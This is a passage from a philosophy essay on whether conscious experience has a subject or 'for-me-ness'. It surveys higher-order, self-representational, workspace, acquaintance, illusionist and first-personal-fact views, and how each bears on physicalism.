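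Nida-Rümelin has a more illuminating reply. She argues that being aware of a colour, in the way Eloise is, just is having a certain experience, so attending to the colour is one way of attending to the experience. We should therefore expect Eloise to find nothing but the tree, and her finding nothing else doesn't show that she is unaware of seeing it. But these replies defend only the claim that conscious experiences are conscious for someone. They don't show that all of Eloise's experiences share a further feature.

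### Whether reflection creates what it reports

If someone asks Ana whether the taste is hers, she will say yes at once. Critics suspect that the question itself creates the sense of ownership, the way opening a fridge turns on its light. If so, her answer doesn't show that the sense was there before she was asked.

Howell and Thompson think the sense that experiences are "mine" arises in much this way. When Ana reflects, she already firmly believes, for example, that every experience belongs to someone and that no two people can share one. She then judges that the tasting is hers. Before that, the experience didn't need to include whose it was, because the question hadn't come up. Similarly, if her wrist hurts, she grabs it without first having to learn from the pain that she is the one in pain.

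They grant that people have some sense of themselves even when not reflecting, but trace it to more familiar kinds of experience. We feel able to direct our attention and act on what we perceive. Things please or upset us, look near or far, and seem within reach or too heavy to lift. We also have a constant background sense of heartbeat, hunger and muscle tension. Each of these experiences has its own qualitative character, so together they could explain much of why for-me-ness seems real, without a single feature that all experiences share.

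Kriegel argues that his theory predicts critics' failure to find for-me-ness when they look inward. He thinks our awareness of our own experiences is normally at the margin of consciousness, like a concertgoer's awareness of the violas while attending to the rest of the orchestra. Introspecting an experience moves that awareness to the centre, so he concludes that marginal awareness cannot be introspected.

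Howell and Thompson make two objections. First, defenders of transparency don't limit their claim to introspection. They think it even more obvious that people don't think of their experiences as experiences before they introspect. Second, bringing something to the centre of attention doesn't destroy it. A concertgoer who starts attending to the violas hears them more clearly. If Ana had been marginally aware of her experience all along, she should find that same awareness, more clearly, when she introspects. This second objection seems right to both methodological sceptics and sympathisers, because even if Kriegel could explain why nobody finds marginal awareness, he would still need another reason to believe in it.

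Nida-Rümelin rejects Kriegel's picture for a different reason. The comparison with the violas treats Ana's experience as one more thing that appears to her, alongside the coffee and the cup. If it were, her awareness of it would be a second experience, she would need a third to be aware of the second, and so on without end. Nida-Rümelin thinks primitive awareness is neither central nor marginal, because it consists in having the experience, not observing it.

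There is a better argument that reflection finds something already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* quotes Sartre's example of counting cigarettes. He is thinking about the cigarettes, not himself, but if someone asks what he is doing, he replies at once that he is counting. Zahavi and Kriegel add that when someone knocks at the door, the knock may be news to you, but the fact that you are hearing it is not further news. They think the best explanation is that you were aware of the experience from the start.

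Joseph Schear objects that people can also say at once that the world is more than five minutes old, and nobody supposes that they were conscious of this all along. Zahavi and Kriegel answer that people have had plenty of time to learn the age of the world, whereas the experience of hearing the knock has only just begun. Schear's own explanation is that people who can think about themselves are always ready to notice what they are experiencing. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that this readiness must have some basis, just as a vase is fragile because it is made of thin glass, and they propose for-me-ness as the basis.

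They are probably right that there must be a basis, but the conscious hearing could provide it. If you hear the knock consciously and have the concepts of hearing and of yourself, you have what you need to answer. The "I" in "I hear a knock" may come from those concepts. The example supports the claim that people are aware of their experiences in having them, but not the claim that they are also aware of themselves.

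### More than ownership

Zahavi may need only what he calls the minimalist reading, on which for-me-ness is just the fact that an experience is present to its subject in a way that it isn't present to anybody else. He contrasts this with a feeling of warmth and familiarity towards one's own thoughts, which he agrees can be absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that the phenomenologists' claim is as deflationary as their critics could want, since it adds nothing beyond the experience. Howell and Thompson could accept nearly all of this, but they would still object that for-me-ness in this sense fails their second condition, because it doesn't present a self.

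Zahavi's answer changes what "self" means. He identifies the self, in its most basic form, with the first-personal way in which experience is given, so to be aware of an experience is already to be aware of oneself. Guillot points out that this identification needs an independent argument. Zahavi argues that the alternatives are worse, because if the self were simply a brain or an organism, he would still be a self after becoming a zombie. We can avoid that strange result by requiring that a subject be able to have experiences, without making the subject a feature of them.

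Strawson tries to reach the same conclusion without redefining the self. He argues that awareness is a property of a subject, and that to be aware of a thing's property is to be aware of the thing, so anyone who is aware of their own awareness is aware of a subject. An example that Howell and Thompson use for another purpose shows the limits of this argument. A person can see the green of a caterpillar on a leaf without realising that a caterpillar is there. In a sense they have seen the caterpillar, but not as a caterpillar. Similarly, Ana may be aware of her tasting, which is in fact a state of herself, without being aware of herself as its subject.

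The view is therefore defensible only in a modest version, on which each experience is part of what it is like to be its subject at the time. This is a stronger claim than that experiences have owners, since Ana also owns what goes on in her liver, and there is nothing it is like for her to have that. But it doesn't imply that her experience of the coffee has a second element besides the bitterness, or that she notices herself. Nida-Rümelin may be right that every experience also involves some awareness of being its subject, though none of these arguments should convince someone who reflects and doesn't find that awareness.

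Experiential subjectivity doesn't depend on for-me-ness being a distinct part of phenomenal character. Even if it isn't, physicalists still have to explain why some of the processes in Ana's body are like something for her and others are not.

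## Physicalist accounts of how experience comes to have a subject

Ana's brain controls the width of her pupils and registers the taste of her coffee, but only the taste is like something for her. A physicalist will want to explain this difference by how her brain works. Her brain may make the taste available to speech and memory, or it may represent her tasting as well as the coffee. But whatever organisation the physicalist proposes, it seems conceivable that a brain could have it without there being anyone for whom it was like anything.

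### Zombies and the missing subject

The zombie argument turns this thought into an objection to physicalism. Applied to experiential subjectivity, it runs as follows:

1. Our world contains subjects of experience.
2. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but contains no subjects of experience.
3. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
4. If it is possible, the existence of subjects does not supervene on the physical.
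5. If physicalism is true, the existence of subjects does supervene on the physical.
6. So physicalism is false.

The imagined world has to lack subjects of experience. If coffee tasted to Ana's duplicate the way milk tastes to Ana, that would threaten physicalism, but the duplicate would still be one. There is nothing it is like to be zombie Ana, so she is a subject only in the much thinner sense that she has properties, such as her height and haircut. Duncan (2018) points out in *Subjectivity as Self-Acquaintance* that a red ball is the subject of its redness in this sense.

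To refute physicalism, an imagined world without consciousness must also contain everything physical in ours, including all our brains, working exactly as they do here. In the lecture *Understanding Consciousness*, Van Gulick observes that we seem able to imagine a world of rivers, mountains, bacteria and plants without any conscious mind. Physicalists can agree that such a world is possible, because it has no brains in it.

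Some physicalists deny that anyone can conceive of this. Goff's *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism* reports that physicalists used to hold that the concept of pain picks out whatever state plays a certain role. If so, anyone who claims to imagine a state playing that role without pain is contradicting themselves. The history of biology gives this view some support. A century ago, some scientists thought that life required special forces beyond physics and chemistry. Biologists have since learned how molecules carry out growth, metabolism and reproduction, and few people would now claim to imagine a molecular duplicate of a moose that did all this without being alive.

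Chalmers replies that growth, metabolism and reproduction are things organisms do, so explaining life only required explaining how they do these things. Zombie Ana does everything Ana does, and it still seems an open question whether there is anything it is like to be her. Van Gulick hopes that detailed theories of what consciousness does will eventually supply the missing insight, and perhaps they will. For now, the comparison with life gives us a reason to distrust our imaginations, but it doesn't show that the idea of a zombie is contradictory.

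Physicalists more often reject the third premise. They hold that being a subject is some physical or functional process, and that a world with the process but no subject is as impossible as a world with H2O but no water. This reply would protect supervenience, but it would not explain which process it is, or why that process should involve there being someone.

### Sally and her duplicate

A physicalist does not have to find something in Ana's brain that makes her experiences hers and nobody else's. Howell and Thompson show why in their objection to a for-me-ness unique to each person. Suppose Sally's experiences had such a feature, "Sallyishness", and imagine Sally\*, an exact physical duplicate of Sally. Since Sally\* is a different person, her experiences would lack Sallyishness and have some character of their own. Two physically identical people would then have experiences with different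 phenomenal characters, so supervenience would fail and physicalism would be false.

Howell and Thompson think it implausible that the mere possibility of physical duplicates could refute physicalism, so they conclude that there is probably no such thing as Sallyishness. An opponent of physicalism might call this reasoning biased, but Howell and Thompson also argue independently that, for any experience a person has, it seems conceivable that someone else could have one exactly like it. A physicalist could try to rescue Sallyishness by tying it to something that duplicates don't share, such as their location, but it is hard to believe that drinking coffee would feel different to Sally\* just because she was in another town.

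Physicalists can give up Sallyishness without losing much. If Sally and Sally\* both drink coffee, there are still two tastings, just as two coins from the same mould are two coins. In *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance*, Kenneth Williford argues that people confuse subjective character with individuality. We don't pick out our own experiences by a mark of ownership. He also notes that he can't learn by introspection whether one of Napoleon's buttons had blood on it on the morning of the Battle of Jena, although the answer would help settle which of many nearly identical people, in nearly identical possible worlds, he is. A person can therefore be self-aware without knowing what makes them that individual. Physicalists need to explain only a general feature that Sally, Sally\* and Ana share and a coffee machine lacks.

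### Higher-order thoughts

The philosopher David Rosenthal starts from the idea that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is aware of being in it. If Ana's brain registered bitterness but she was in no way aware of tasting anything, it would be odd to say that she consciously tasted the coffee. Rosenthal explains this awareness as representation: Ana is aware of her tasting because she has a suitable thought about it, roughly "I am tasting something bitter." This higher-order thought makes the tasting conscious, although the thought itself is normally unconscious. When Ana introspects, she has a further thought about the higher-order thought, and this makes the higher-order thought conscious too.

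Physicalists like this approach because, as Giustina notes in *Inner Acquaintance Theories of Consciousness*, representation occurs in nature outside conscious minds. If causes and functions can explain representation, and consciousness is a kind of representation, then consciousness has a physical explanation too. Lycan's inner sense theory is similar but uses a kind of perception instead of a thought.

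Nida-Rümelin's worry about an endless series of awarenesses doesn't arise here, because Rosenthal allows the higher-order thought to be unconscious, so Ana needs no further thought to make it conscious. But it is then unclear how the thought could have the effect he claims. Alvin Goldman raised this difficulty as the problem of the rock. Thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, so why should thinking about a brain state make that state conscious? A defender can answer that a "conscious" state is by definition a mental state its subject is aware of, and a rock isn't a mental state. This explains how we use the word, but not how two representations, neither conscious on its own, together amount to someone tasting coffee.

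A further problem is that people can have thoughts about things that don't exist. Suppose Ana has the higher-order thought that she is seeing a red rose, but nothing in her visual system represents a rose. If the thought determines what her experience is like, everything will seem to her just as if she were seeing one. Giustina finds it very implausible that an experience that doesn't exist could appear to someone in this way. Rosenthal accepts such cases, but Williford shows that the theory, taken literally, then implies that a nonexistent state is conscious. The more sensible reading is that the higher-order thought is enough by itself for consciousness. But this gives up the idea that made the theory attractive, that a state becomes conscious because someone is aware of it. Rosenthal would be identifying consciousness with thoughts of a certain sort, and we could ask why those thoughts,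 out of everything the brain represents, should give experience a subject.

### States that represent themselves

Kriegel agrees with Rosenthal that people are aware of all their conscious states and that this awareness is representation. But he thinks for-me-ness is part of what experience is like, so he doesn't believe an unconscious thought could provide it. He proposes that Ana's tasting represents both the coffee and itself, so there is no second state that needs a third to make it conscious.

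Levine, in a review of Kriegel's *Subjective Consciousness*, reports the official version of the theory. A mental state has subjective character if and only if it represents itself in a way that meets three conditions:

- It represents itself non-derivatively. Words on a screen mean something only because people use them to mean it, whereas mental states have their content without such help.
- It represents itself specifically. It picks out that very state, and not just any state that fits a description such as "all the mental states I am in now".
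- It represents itself essentially. It does so in the way that "I" or "this very state" does, and not through a description that happens to be true of it.

Kriegel's main argument against Rosenthal concerns how we know about for-me-ness. If for-me-ness is not itself conscious, we must have found it by introspection. But we introspect only a few of our experiences, and introspecting an experience is itself a way of becoming aware of it, so those few would be a biased sample. Levine answers that Kriegel confuses two levels. On Rosenthal's theory, introspection adds a third-level thought and finds the second-level thought that was already there, so the sample need not be biased. The starting point that Kriegel and Rosenthal share, that people are aware of every conscious state, is also open to doubt. Gertler (2012), in *Conscious states as objects of awareness*, argues that Kriegel's case for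 this claim leaves room for a less radical view, and that one can have the main benefits of his theory without the claim.

It is also hard to see how a physical state could represent itself. On many physicalist theories, a state represents whatever reliably causes it, but no state causes itself. On others, a state represents something because of how it is disposed to affect speech and planning. Ana's awareness of her tasting would then be only a disposition, whereas Kriegel thinks this awareness is actually present in her experience. He therefore divides the state into two parts, one representing the coffee and the other representing the first part. He suggests that the brain joins them by making groups of neurons fire in synchrony, as it may do when it combines the colour and shape of a red square. The second part represents the first directly and the whole state indirectly, just as a picture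 of the front of a house is also a picture of the house.

Levine thinks neither comparison works, and says that Kriegel "exchanges the mystery of consciousness for the mystery of the Trinity". The visual system combines red and square into a single representation of a red square, but Kriegel doesn't say what would result from combining a representation of coffee with a representation of that representation. If their contents merge, there are no longer two parts, one representing the other. If they don't merge, there are two states that happen to fire together, and the theory is hardly different from Rosenthal's.

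A picture of the front of a house doesn't show the back. If Ana's tasting represents itself only in that indirect way, its for-me-ness is no more present to her than the back of the house is to someone looking at the picture. The problem of missing targets also returns, since the second part of the state could presumably occur without the first. Kriegel can reply that there would then be no complete state for it to represent. But he can't explain why anything would seem different to Ana, because on his theory what an experience is like depends on how the second part represents the first.

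Suppose physicalists solved all these problems and showed how a brain state can represent itself. Levine objects, in a passage that Giustina quotes, that this would still be "more representation of the same kind". Kriegel thinks that representing the coffee isn't enough for consciousness, and it is unclear why representing one more thing would be. The sentence "This sentence is written in English" represents itself but has no experiences. Kriegel can exclude the sentence because its meaning derives from us, but Williford has a natural example that comes close to self-representation. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the splash of a beaver's tail can represent the time at which it occurs, and nobody thinks this makes the splash conscious. Levine concludes that an experience must involve a special kind of representation, one that puts the subject in direct touch with it. Kriegel could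 adopt that view, but he would lose the advantage of explaining consciousness in terms of something physicalists already hope to explain.

Howell and Thompson make a related point about the subject. When Ana is aware of a stop sign, the sign doesn't acquire any me-ness, and they don't see why her awareness should acquire it when she is aware of that instead. If her tasting represents itself, it represents a tasting, which isn't the same as representing Ana. Kriegel partly concedes this, since he allows that infants and animals may have self-representing states without any awareness of themselves. Howell and Thompson also find it strange to say that a state is aware of itself, because only subjects are aware of things. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for Kriegel's explanation of experiential subjectivity. A self-representing state has two contents, but someone has to be aware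 of them, and the theory appears to presuppose that person.

Another of Williford's objections starts from the physicalist theories of representation he finds most plausible, on which what a state represents depends on its history. If lightning assembled an exact copy of Ana in a swamp, the copy's brain states would lack the right history and so would represent nothing. Rosenthal's and Kriegel's theories would then imply that the copy was not conscious. Williford finds it absurd that whether someone is conscious now could depend on how their atoms came together. This would be consistent with supervenience, because the history of those atoms is a physical fact. But a physicalist who rejected Sallyishness because duplicates ought to have the same kind of experience could not comfortably accept that one duplicate has experiences and another has none. Theories on which representation depends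 only on what is inside the head avoid this result, though Williford thinks they have equally difficult problems.

### The virtual self

Van Gulick thinks it is hopeless to look for the subject in a single brain state. Explaining how a local state could by itself be an experience of red would be like explaining the value of a banknote without mentioning the economy. In his view, the brain as a whole has to constitute a subject. He suggests how it might do so by adding to the global neuronal workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed.

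The theory draws on experiments that compare conscious with unconscious perception. In some, researchers show people a picture for about 50 milliseconds, then immediately show them another. People report seeing only the second, but the first still affects them. After an unseen picture of a tree, for example, they are more likely to take the word "palm" to mean a tree than part of a hand. Brain scans show that seen and unseen pictures both activate the visual cortex, including areas that recognise objects. When people consciously see a picture, activity also spreads to the frontal cortex, which sends back signals that sustain the visual activity. According to the theory, the information has then entered a "workspace" that makes it available to speech, planning and many other systems. Van Gulick warns that such findings don't settle what consciousness is, because the extra activity could be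 a cause or an effect of it.

Van Gulick also accepts the usual objection to the theory, which uses Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if people can report it and use it to guide a wide range of actions. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The workspace seems to explain only access consciousness. Zombie Ana would also have a workspace that let her report "bitter", but she would not experience any taste.

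Van Gulick therefore also requires the contents in the workspace to fit together as if from the perspective of a single subject, a perspective he calls the virtual self. The idea comes from Dennett, who described the self as a "center of narrative gravity". It is the point of view from which a story makes sense as a whole, and is neither the story's author nor one of its characters. Tim Bayne holds that selves of this virtual kind are the only ones there are, but Van Gulick wants something more robust. He proposes that when a system's contents define a virtual self, the system as a whole is a real self and its contents become experiences at the same moment, so neither the self nor its experiences come first. He contrasts this with Cartesian accounts, on which the self exists independently and creates its experiences, and with bundle theories, on which experiences come first and together make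 up a self.

He is less careful about this in his earlier lecture, where he says that a self comes into being when a set of experiences coheres from a single point of view, but also holds that no experience can exist without a subject. If so, the first subject can't be made of experiences. The 2024 version avoids this circularity by starting with contents that are not yet experiences.

Van Gulick's proposal also escapes the regress, because the virtual self is a point of view and not an inner observer who would need a point of view of its own. Nor does it require a separate thought about the tasting, which could occur without any tasting. Van Gulick (2022), in *Consciousness and Self-awareness*, describes the self-awareness in workspace states as implicit. He has to say that the implied point of view must belong to someone, because on his view a system that represents the world in this unified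 way thereby becomes a subject. Some representations do make themselves true. If enough islanders treat certain shells as money, the shells are money. But a driving game shows the road as it would look to someone at the wheel, even though nobody is in the car.

Van Gulick could reply that a brain uses its representations to look after itself, while a game doesn't use its images that way. This is a real difference, but Zombie Ana's brain looks after itself just as well as Ana's does. Van Gulick's proposal, which he calls a "brief speculative sketch", describes a way for a system to represent the world as a subject would, but it doesn't explain why doing so amounts to being aware of anything.

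The proposal also implies, though he doesn't discuss this, that it may not always be clear how many subjects a brain has, because integration comes in degrees. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of some patients' brains. When experimenters briefly show these patients different pictures on the left and right, each hand picks out an object that matches the picture on its own side, and the patients often can't explain what the left hand did. There may be no definite answer to whether the contents of such a brain define one point of view or two. Yet it seems that either there is someone to whom the picture on the left looks some way or there isn't, and a physicalist who accepts the vagueness has to give up this natural belief.

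### Acquaintance

Philosophers who are dissatisfied with representation often turn to integration instead, according to *Integration vs. representation*, a commentary on Williford. Williford is among those who appeal to acquaintance, Bertrand Russell's term for direct awareness that doesn't depend on inference or a chain of causes. When Ana hears a friend on the phone, she is aware of her friend only through the sound, and there might be nobody at the other end. But if she is acquainted with a taste, the taste must exist. As Giustina points out, this rules out the missing targets that are a problem for Rosenthal. But defining a relation that avoids this problem doesn't explain how a brain could be acquainted with anything.

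Levine came to favour acquaintance because he thought Kriegel's theory failed. He thinks experience involves both awareness and something one is aware of, but that these are more closely united than a representation and its object could be. This view doesn't by itself conflict with physicalism. According to *Review of Levine's Purple Haze*, his 2001 book defended materialism while denying that anyone could derive facts about experience from physical facts. He has since proposed a fundamental law that produces experience from the output of perception and thought. This proposal conflicts with physicalism, because a world could match ours physically and lack the law, and it also leaves experience with no effects on the physical world.

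Williford, a physicalist, holds that whatever appears must appear to someone or something, and also that Hume was right that we don't find a self among our experiences. These convictions seem to conflict, but he reconciles them by arguing that the subject is the episode of experience itself. When Ana drinks coffee in a café, the taste of the coffee, the warmth of the cup and the noise of the room appear in her present episode somewhat as parts belong to a whole. The whole episode also appears to itself. On this view, Hume missed the subject because he was looking for another part. Opponents of such views object that a knife can't cut itself, and supporters reply that a candle flame lights itself as well as the room. These analogies prove nothing, but Williford is right that a thing can be related to itself without contradiction, and no second episode is needed to make the first one appear.

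Williford identifies this self-acquaintance with some as yet undiscovered physical process in the brain. One objection is that acquaintance seems simple, whereas brain processes are complex. Williford replies that not seeming complex is different from seeming simple. In a well-known stage illusion, the audience can't see a woman's head and gets the impression that she has none. Introspection may mislead us similarly, by failing to reveal a complexity that is there. He hopes that researchers will build mathematical models of the structure of experience and then look for a brain process with the same structure. Even if they find one, he expects it will always seem a brute fact that this process is consciousness, but he thinks we will get used to it, as we have got used to water being H2O.

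Duncan thinks it is a category mistake to identify a subject with an experience, since people have experiences rather than being them. Williford, who identifies the two, answers that "I" normally refers to a long series of connected episodes, not just the present one. For a physicalist the bigger worry is that a structure in the brain could match the structure of experience perfectly, and we could still ask why anything appeared to it. Williford thinks this question is confused, because identities have no explanation. He may be right, but his account would then locate the subject without making it any easier to see how a brain could have one. To his credit, he doesn't claim that representation already explains this.

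Duncan's theory is that subjectivity is a person's acquaintance with themselves as the subject of their experiences. Someone can be aware of a house down the street without being aware of its owner, and he argues that a person could likewise be aware of an experience without being aware of whose it is. So he thinks that higher-order and self-representational theories leave the subject out. He is explicitly neutral about physicalism, so his theory is compatible with it. But he sets aside the question of how there can be conscious awareness at all, so a physicalist who accepted his theory would need another one to explain how a brain comes to have self-awareness.

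Acquaintance itself might have a physical explanation. Giustina suggests that a person is acquainted with a mental state when it is literally part of another of their mental states, which is close to Balog's account of phenomenal concepts. *Natural Acquaintance* concludes that the relation could have a physical implementation, and that whether it is wholly physical depends on whether physicalism is true. This seems correct, because nothing in the idea of direct awareness implies that it is non-physical. But brain states are often parts of larger brain states without anyone being aware of them, so containment alone cannot explain why people are aware of some states and not others.

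### Illusionism

Illusionists, including Dennett, Keith Frankish and François Kammerer, reject the first premise of the zombie argument. They deny that our world contains subjects of experience, if this means beings for whom there is something it is like to taste coffee. On their view, our world is therefore the zombie world. They accept that Ana detects bitterness, enjoys it and remembers it, but they think her brain misrepresents her when it represents her as having an experience with a phenomenal character. According to Giustina, most philosophers think an experience cannot appear to someone unless it exists, whereas illusionists think all our seemingly conscious experiences appear to us without existing.

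This goes much further than saying that the self is an illusion. Howell and Thompson mention an interpretation of early Buddhist thought in which people construct a self by identifying with what passes through their minds, and then mistake it for something that was there all along. Someone could accept that interpretation, and also believe that the sense of "mineness" comes from reflection, without doubting that coffee tastes like something to Ana.

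Illusionists still have to explain why Ana is so sure that she experiences a bitter taste. This means explaining how her brain produces a judgement, which doesn't raise the same difficulty as explaining experience. Other physicalists and many dualists have to explain it too. Zombie Ana, a physical duplicate of Ana who has no experience, would also say, "It tastes bitter to me," and something in her brain would make her say it. If the same physical process fully explains why Ana says it, her conviction is weaker evidence that she has an experience. This is a good reason to take illusionism seriously.

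Many philosophers nevertheless think illusionism defeats itself, because an illusion has to appear to someone, as a stick half under water looks bent to somebody. Williford finds it absurd that it could only appear to us that things appear to us. Illusionists can answer that they mean only that the brain represents something false. A faulty fuel gauge misrepresents how much petrol is in the tank, and nothing appears to the gauge. This answer makes illusionism consistent, and it removes the gap between representation and awareness, since it leaves no further awareness to explain. But it also implies that when Ana has toothache, there is nothing the pain is like for her. She will be more certain that this is false than she could be of any argument for physicalism. Illusionists reply that their theory predicts her certainty, but the theory that she really feels pain also predicts it.

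## The view that reality contains first-personal facts

Rosenthal, Kriegel and Van Gulick all look for the subject of experience in something the brain does. List thinks that even a successful theory of this kind would leave something out. Suppose a book contained every truth that anyone could state without words like "I", "here" and "now". It would include the truths that Ana is tasting coffee and that the tasting exists for her, but Ana couldn't learn from it that she is Ana. According to List, if she said "I am Ana, and I am tasting coffee", she would be stating a further fact about reality, one that holds only from her standpoint.

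DeBrota and List (2026) give an everyday example of a first-personal fact in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. While writing the paper, List could truly say, "I am seeing a beige computer screen." The third-personal fact that List is seeing a beige screen holds for everyone, including DeBrota, but the first-personal fact holds from List's perspective and not from DeBrota's.

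Some authors call these facts "subjective facts", but they differ from the ones Nagel discusses. What coffee tastes like is a subjective fact in Nagel's sense, and Clara understands it as well as Ana does. When Ana says "I am Ana", she expresses a first-personal fact. Ben easily understands what she means, although it isn't true from his standpoint.

### List's argument

In a slightly simplified form, List's first-personal argument against physicalism runs:

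1. Some facts about experience are first-personal.
2. Physical facts are third-personal, meaning that they hold from every standpoint.
3. First-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal facts.
4. So some facts about experience do not supervene on physical facts, and physicalism is false.

List admits that he assumes experience is real, so an illusionist can reject the first premise. A more common objection is that our ways of representing facts are first-personal, but the facts themselves are not. "I" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them and when. On an influential theory of indexicals, when List says "I am in Munich right now", he states the same fact anyone else could state by giving his name and the date. List replies by quoting Chalmers, who thinks it is easy to explain why David Chalmers speaks truly when he says "I am David Chalmers". But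 to Chalmers, the fact that he *is* David Chalmers seems to be something else. List agrees with him that "it is the world as I find it that needs explanation".

To support the second premise, List appeals to the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that objective facts are those that stay the same across frames of reference. Physicists have made much of their progress by looking for such facts. There are possible exceptions, such as the physicist Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, on which some facts about a physical system hold only relative to another system. List therefore limits the premise to physical facts as conventionally understood.

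He explains the third premise with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a position in it. If we move the centre of the actual world from Ana to Clara, every third-personal fact stays the same, but "I am Ana" changes from true to false.

### Nagel's missing fact

List traces the argument to Nagel's 1965 paper *Physicalism*, published nine years before the bat essay. Nagel imagines describing the whole world without indexicals, including everyone's body, memories and feelings, and so Thomas Nagel's too. Yet he writes that "there seems to remain one fact which has not been expressed", namely that he is Thomas Nagel. He means that he is the subject of these experiences and that this person is the centre of his world. This differs from what he would tell a stranger by introducing himself, which he could convey in other words.

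List also quotes a remark about a "single point of view" from Nagel's 1974 bat essay as a statement of the same idea. This is misleading, because the points of view in that essay are types, and Clara can share Ana's type of point of view without being Ana. Nagel's 1965 paper is the actual precursor of List's argument.

### Physicalist replies and dualism

Philosophers who reject the Mary and zombie arguments usually question the step from what people can work out or conceive to what is real or possible. That objection doesn't work against List's argument, because none of his premises is about what anyone can work out or conceive.

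He also wants to avoid a fault he finds in a simpler argument, which starts from the premise that experience could differ without any physical difference. By the definition of "supervenience", that premise only restates the conclusion that experience does not supervene on the physical, so nobody who doubts the conclusion will accept it.

If List's argument works, it also refutes standard dualism. Chalmers compares adding phenomenal properties to the inventory of what exists with the way James Clerk Maxwell and others added electromagnetic fields to Newton's inventory in the nineteenth century. List objects that the longer inventory is still third-personal. It includes the fact that one subject has a pain in the right arm and another has a pain in the left. The philosopher Benj Hellie, who uses this example, asks why the first subject's pain is the one *he* feels, and calls this the "vertiginous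 question". Dualists can say that the question has no answer and that it is a brute fact which subject he is. List is willing to accept that, but he thinks standard dualism cannot include even the brute fact. Nagel made a similar point in 1965. A soul would be one more thing with states of its own, and we could still ask what made those states mine.

This makes the argument broader, but less of a threat to physicalism in particular. If it succeeds, no impersonal description of the world is complete, whether it describes atoms or souls, so a physicalist could not avoid this problem by adopting Chalmers's dualism.

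### Lipman's standpoints

In *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, Lipman (2023) uses a formal operator to express what it is for a fact to hold from a standpoint. He writes "@s(p)" for "from the standpoint of s, p". For example, if licorice is tasty from Ana's standpoint, then @Ana(licorice is tasty). A subject s is a standpoint if and only if @s(p) for some p. Lipman assumes that nothing is the case relative to a stone, so a stone is not a standpoint. He calls a fact subjective if it obtains relative to some subjects and not others.

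Lipman uses "@Ana(p)" to mean that the world itself is a certain way relative to Ana, not only that she experiences it that way. He explains this by comparing subjects with times. Suppose a sunflower is straight today and will be bent next week. It is a fact that the flower is straight today, and this will still be a fact next week. Lipman thinks it is also a fact that the flower is straight, period, and that this will stop being a fact when the flower bends. Philosophers call facts of the second kind tensed.

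On Lipman's account, experience has a similar structure. When Ana sees a red tulip, the tulip appears red relative to her, and it also appears red, period. More generally, he claims that for any conscious state m there is some p such that, for any subject s, being in m is at least partly a matter of its being the case both that @s(p) and that p.

The unrelativised p is the controversial part. Many philosophers of time deny that there are tensed facts, and say only that the sunflower is straight at some times and bent at others. Someone could similarly say that the tulip appears red to Ana and that there is no further, unrelativised fact. Lipman resists this because he agrees with Nagel that nobody can fully understand an experience without representing it from the inside. If you think that licorice is tasty to Lucy, you haven't taken up her standpoint, because it is true from everyone's standpoint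 that licorice is tasty *to Lucy*. To take up her standpoint, you have to think that licorice is tasty, in an "immersive" way that you don't act on as you would an ordinary belief. Lipman argues that this requirement would make little sense if there were no such fact to represent.

He then reconstructs Nagel's 1974 argument:

1. For any conscious state m, there is some p such that being in m is partly a matter of both @s(p) and p.
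2. An objective representation is not from the standpoint of only some subjects.
3. For any specific conscious state that someone is in, someone else is not in it.
4. So a representation from the standpoint of only those who are in such a state is not objective.
5. A representation that is not from their standpoint fails to capture fully what being in the state is like.
6. So no objective representation can fully capture what it is to be in a conscious state.

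Lipman argues from a claim about the nature of experience to a limit on objective description, whereas anti-physicalists usually argue from a limit on knowledge to a conclusion about reality. He says that his conclusion is about objective representations, and "not directly naturalism or physicalism". An argument from it against physicalism would need the further premise that everything physical is objective in Lipman's sense, which he doesn't claim.

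Lipman's phenomenal facts also differ from the fact that Nagel thought was missing in 1965. If Ana and Clara have the same taste experience, the same phenomenal fact holds relative to both of them, whereas "I am Ana" is true only from Ana's standpoint. His reconstruction therefore fits the bat essay better than the 1965 paper.

The first premise is the most open to question. A physicalist can agree that understanding an experience requires thinking about it from the inside, and explain this by the nature of phenomenal concepts without adding any facts. A tourist can't use a map until she can think "I am here", but we don't conclude that geographers have overlooked a fact. Lipman could answer that using a map is different from fully understanding a town. Even so, he admits that his argument has force only if his account of experience seems right to the person reflecting on it.

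### One reality and many subjects

If reality contains first-personal facts, it presumably contains both Ana's and Clara's, and these seem to conflict. It is a fact from Ana's standpoint that "I am Ana" and from Clara's that "I am not Ana". List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that any three of the following claims can be true together, but not all four: there are first-personal facts, more than one subject has them, reality is not split into incompatible fragments, and there is only one world.

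Philosophers who believe in first-personal facts therefore have to give up some other assumption about reality. Kit Fine, who named the view first-personal realism without endorsing it, discusses the possibility that reality consists of fragments that do not form a coherent whole. In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, List (2022) rejects the assumption that there is a single world and proposes that each subject has a world centred on them.

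Others treat one subject as special. According to Builes, in *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, Caspar Hare thinks that only the things *I* am directly aware of have the property of being present. Merlo, in *Subjectivism and the Mental*, holds that one's own mental states are special in a way that nobody else's are. Builes writes these special states in capitals. On Merlo's view, I have PAIN, while other people have pain, meaning that they have PAIN from their own points of view. This makes them different from zombies, which have no point of view.

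Merlo anticipates the objection that such a fact is a contradiction in terms, since facts are supposed to hold regardless of anyone's point of view. He replies that some facts are temporary. It can be a fact that it is raining in Paris even though it was dry there this morning. He thinks it can likewise be a fact that his mental states are special even though this isn't so from other points of view.

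The reply makes Merlo's view coherent but not yet attractive. If Ana is special only from her own point of view, the view sounds like the uncontroversial claim that her experiences are present to her and not to other people. If she is special outright, it seems arbitrary that she is special rather than someone else. Builes answers that the present moment is no less arbitrary, since other times were or will be present. But this comparison helps only if the present is special, which many philosophers deny. Builes also concedes that theories that appeal to fragments or many worlds may not capture what attracts people to the view. On those theories, everyone is special in some fragment or world, but nobody is special outright.

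### Perry's shopper and Lewis's gods

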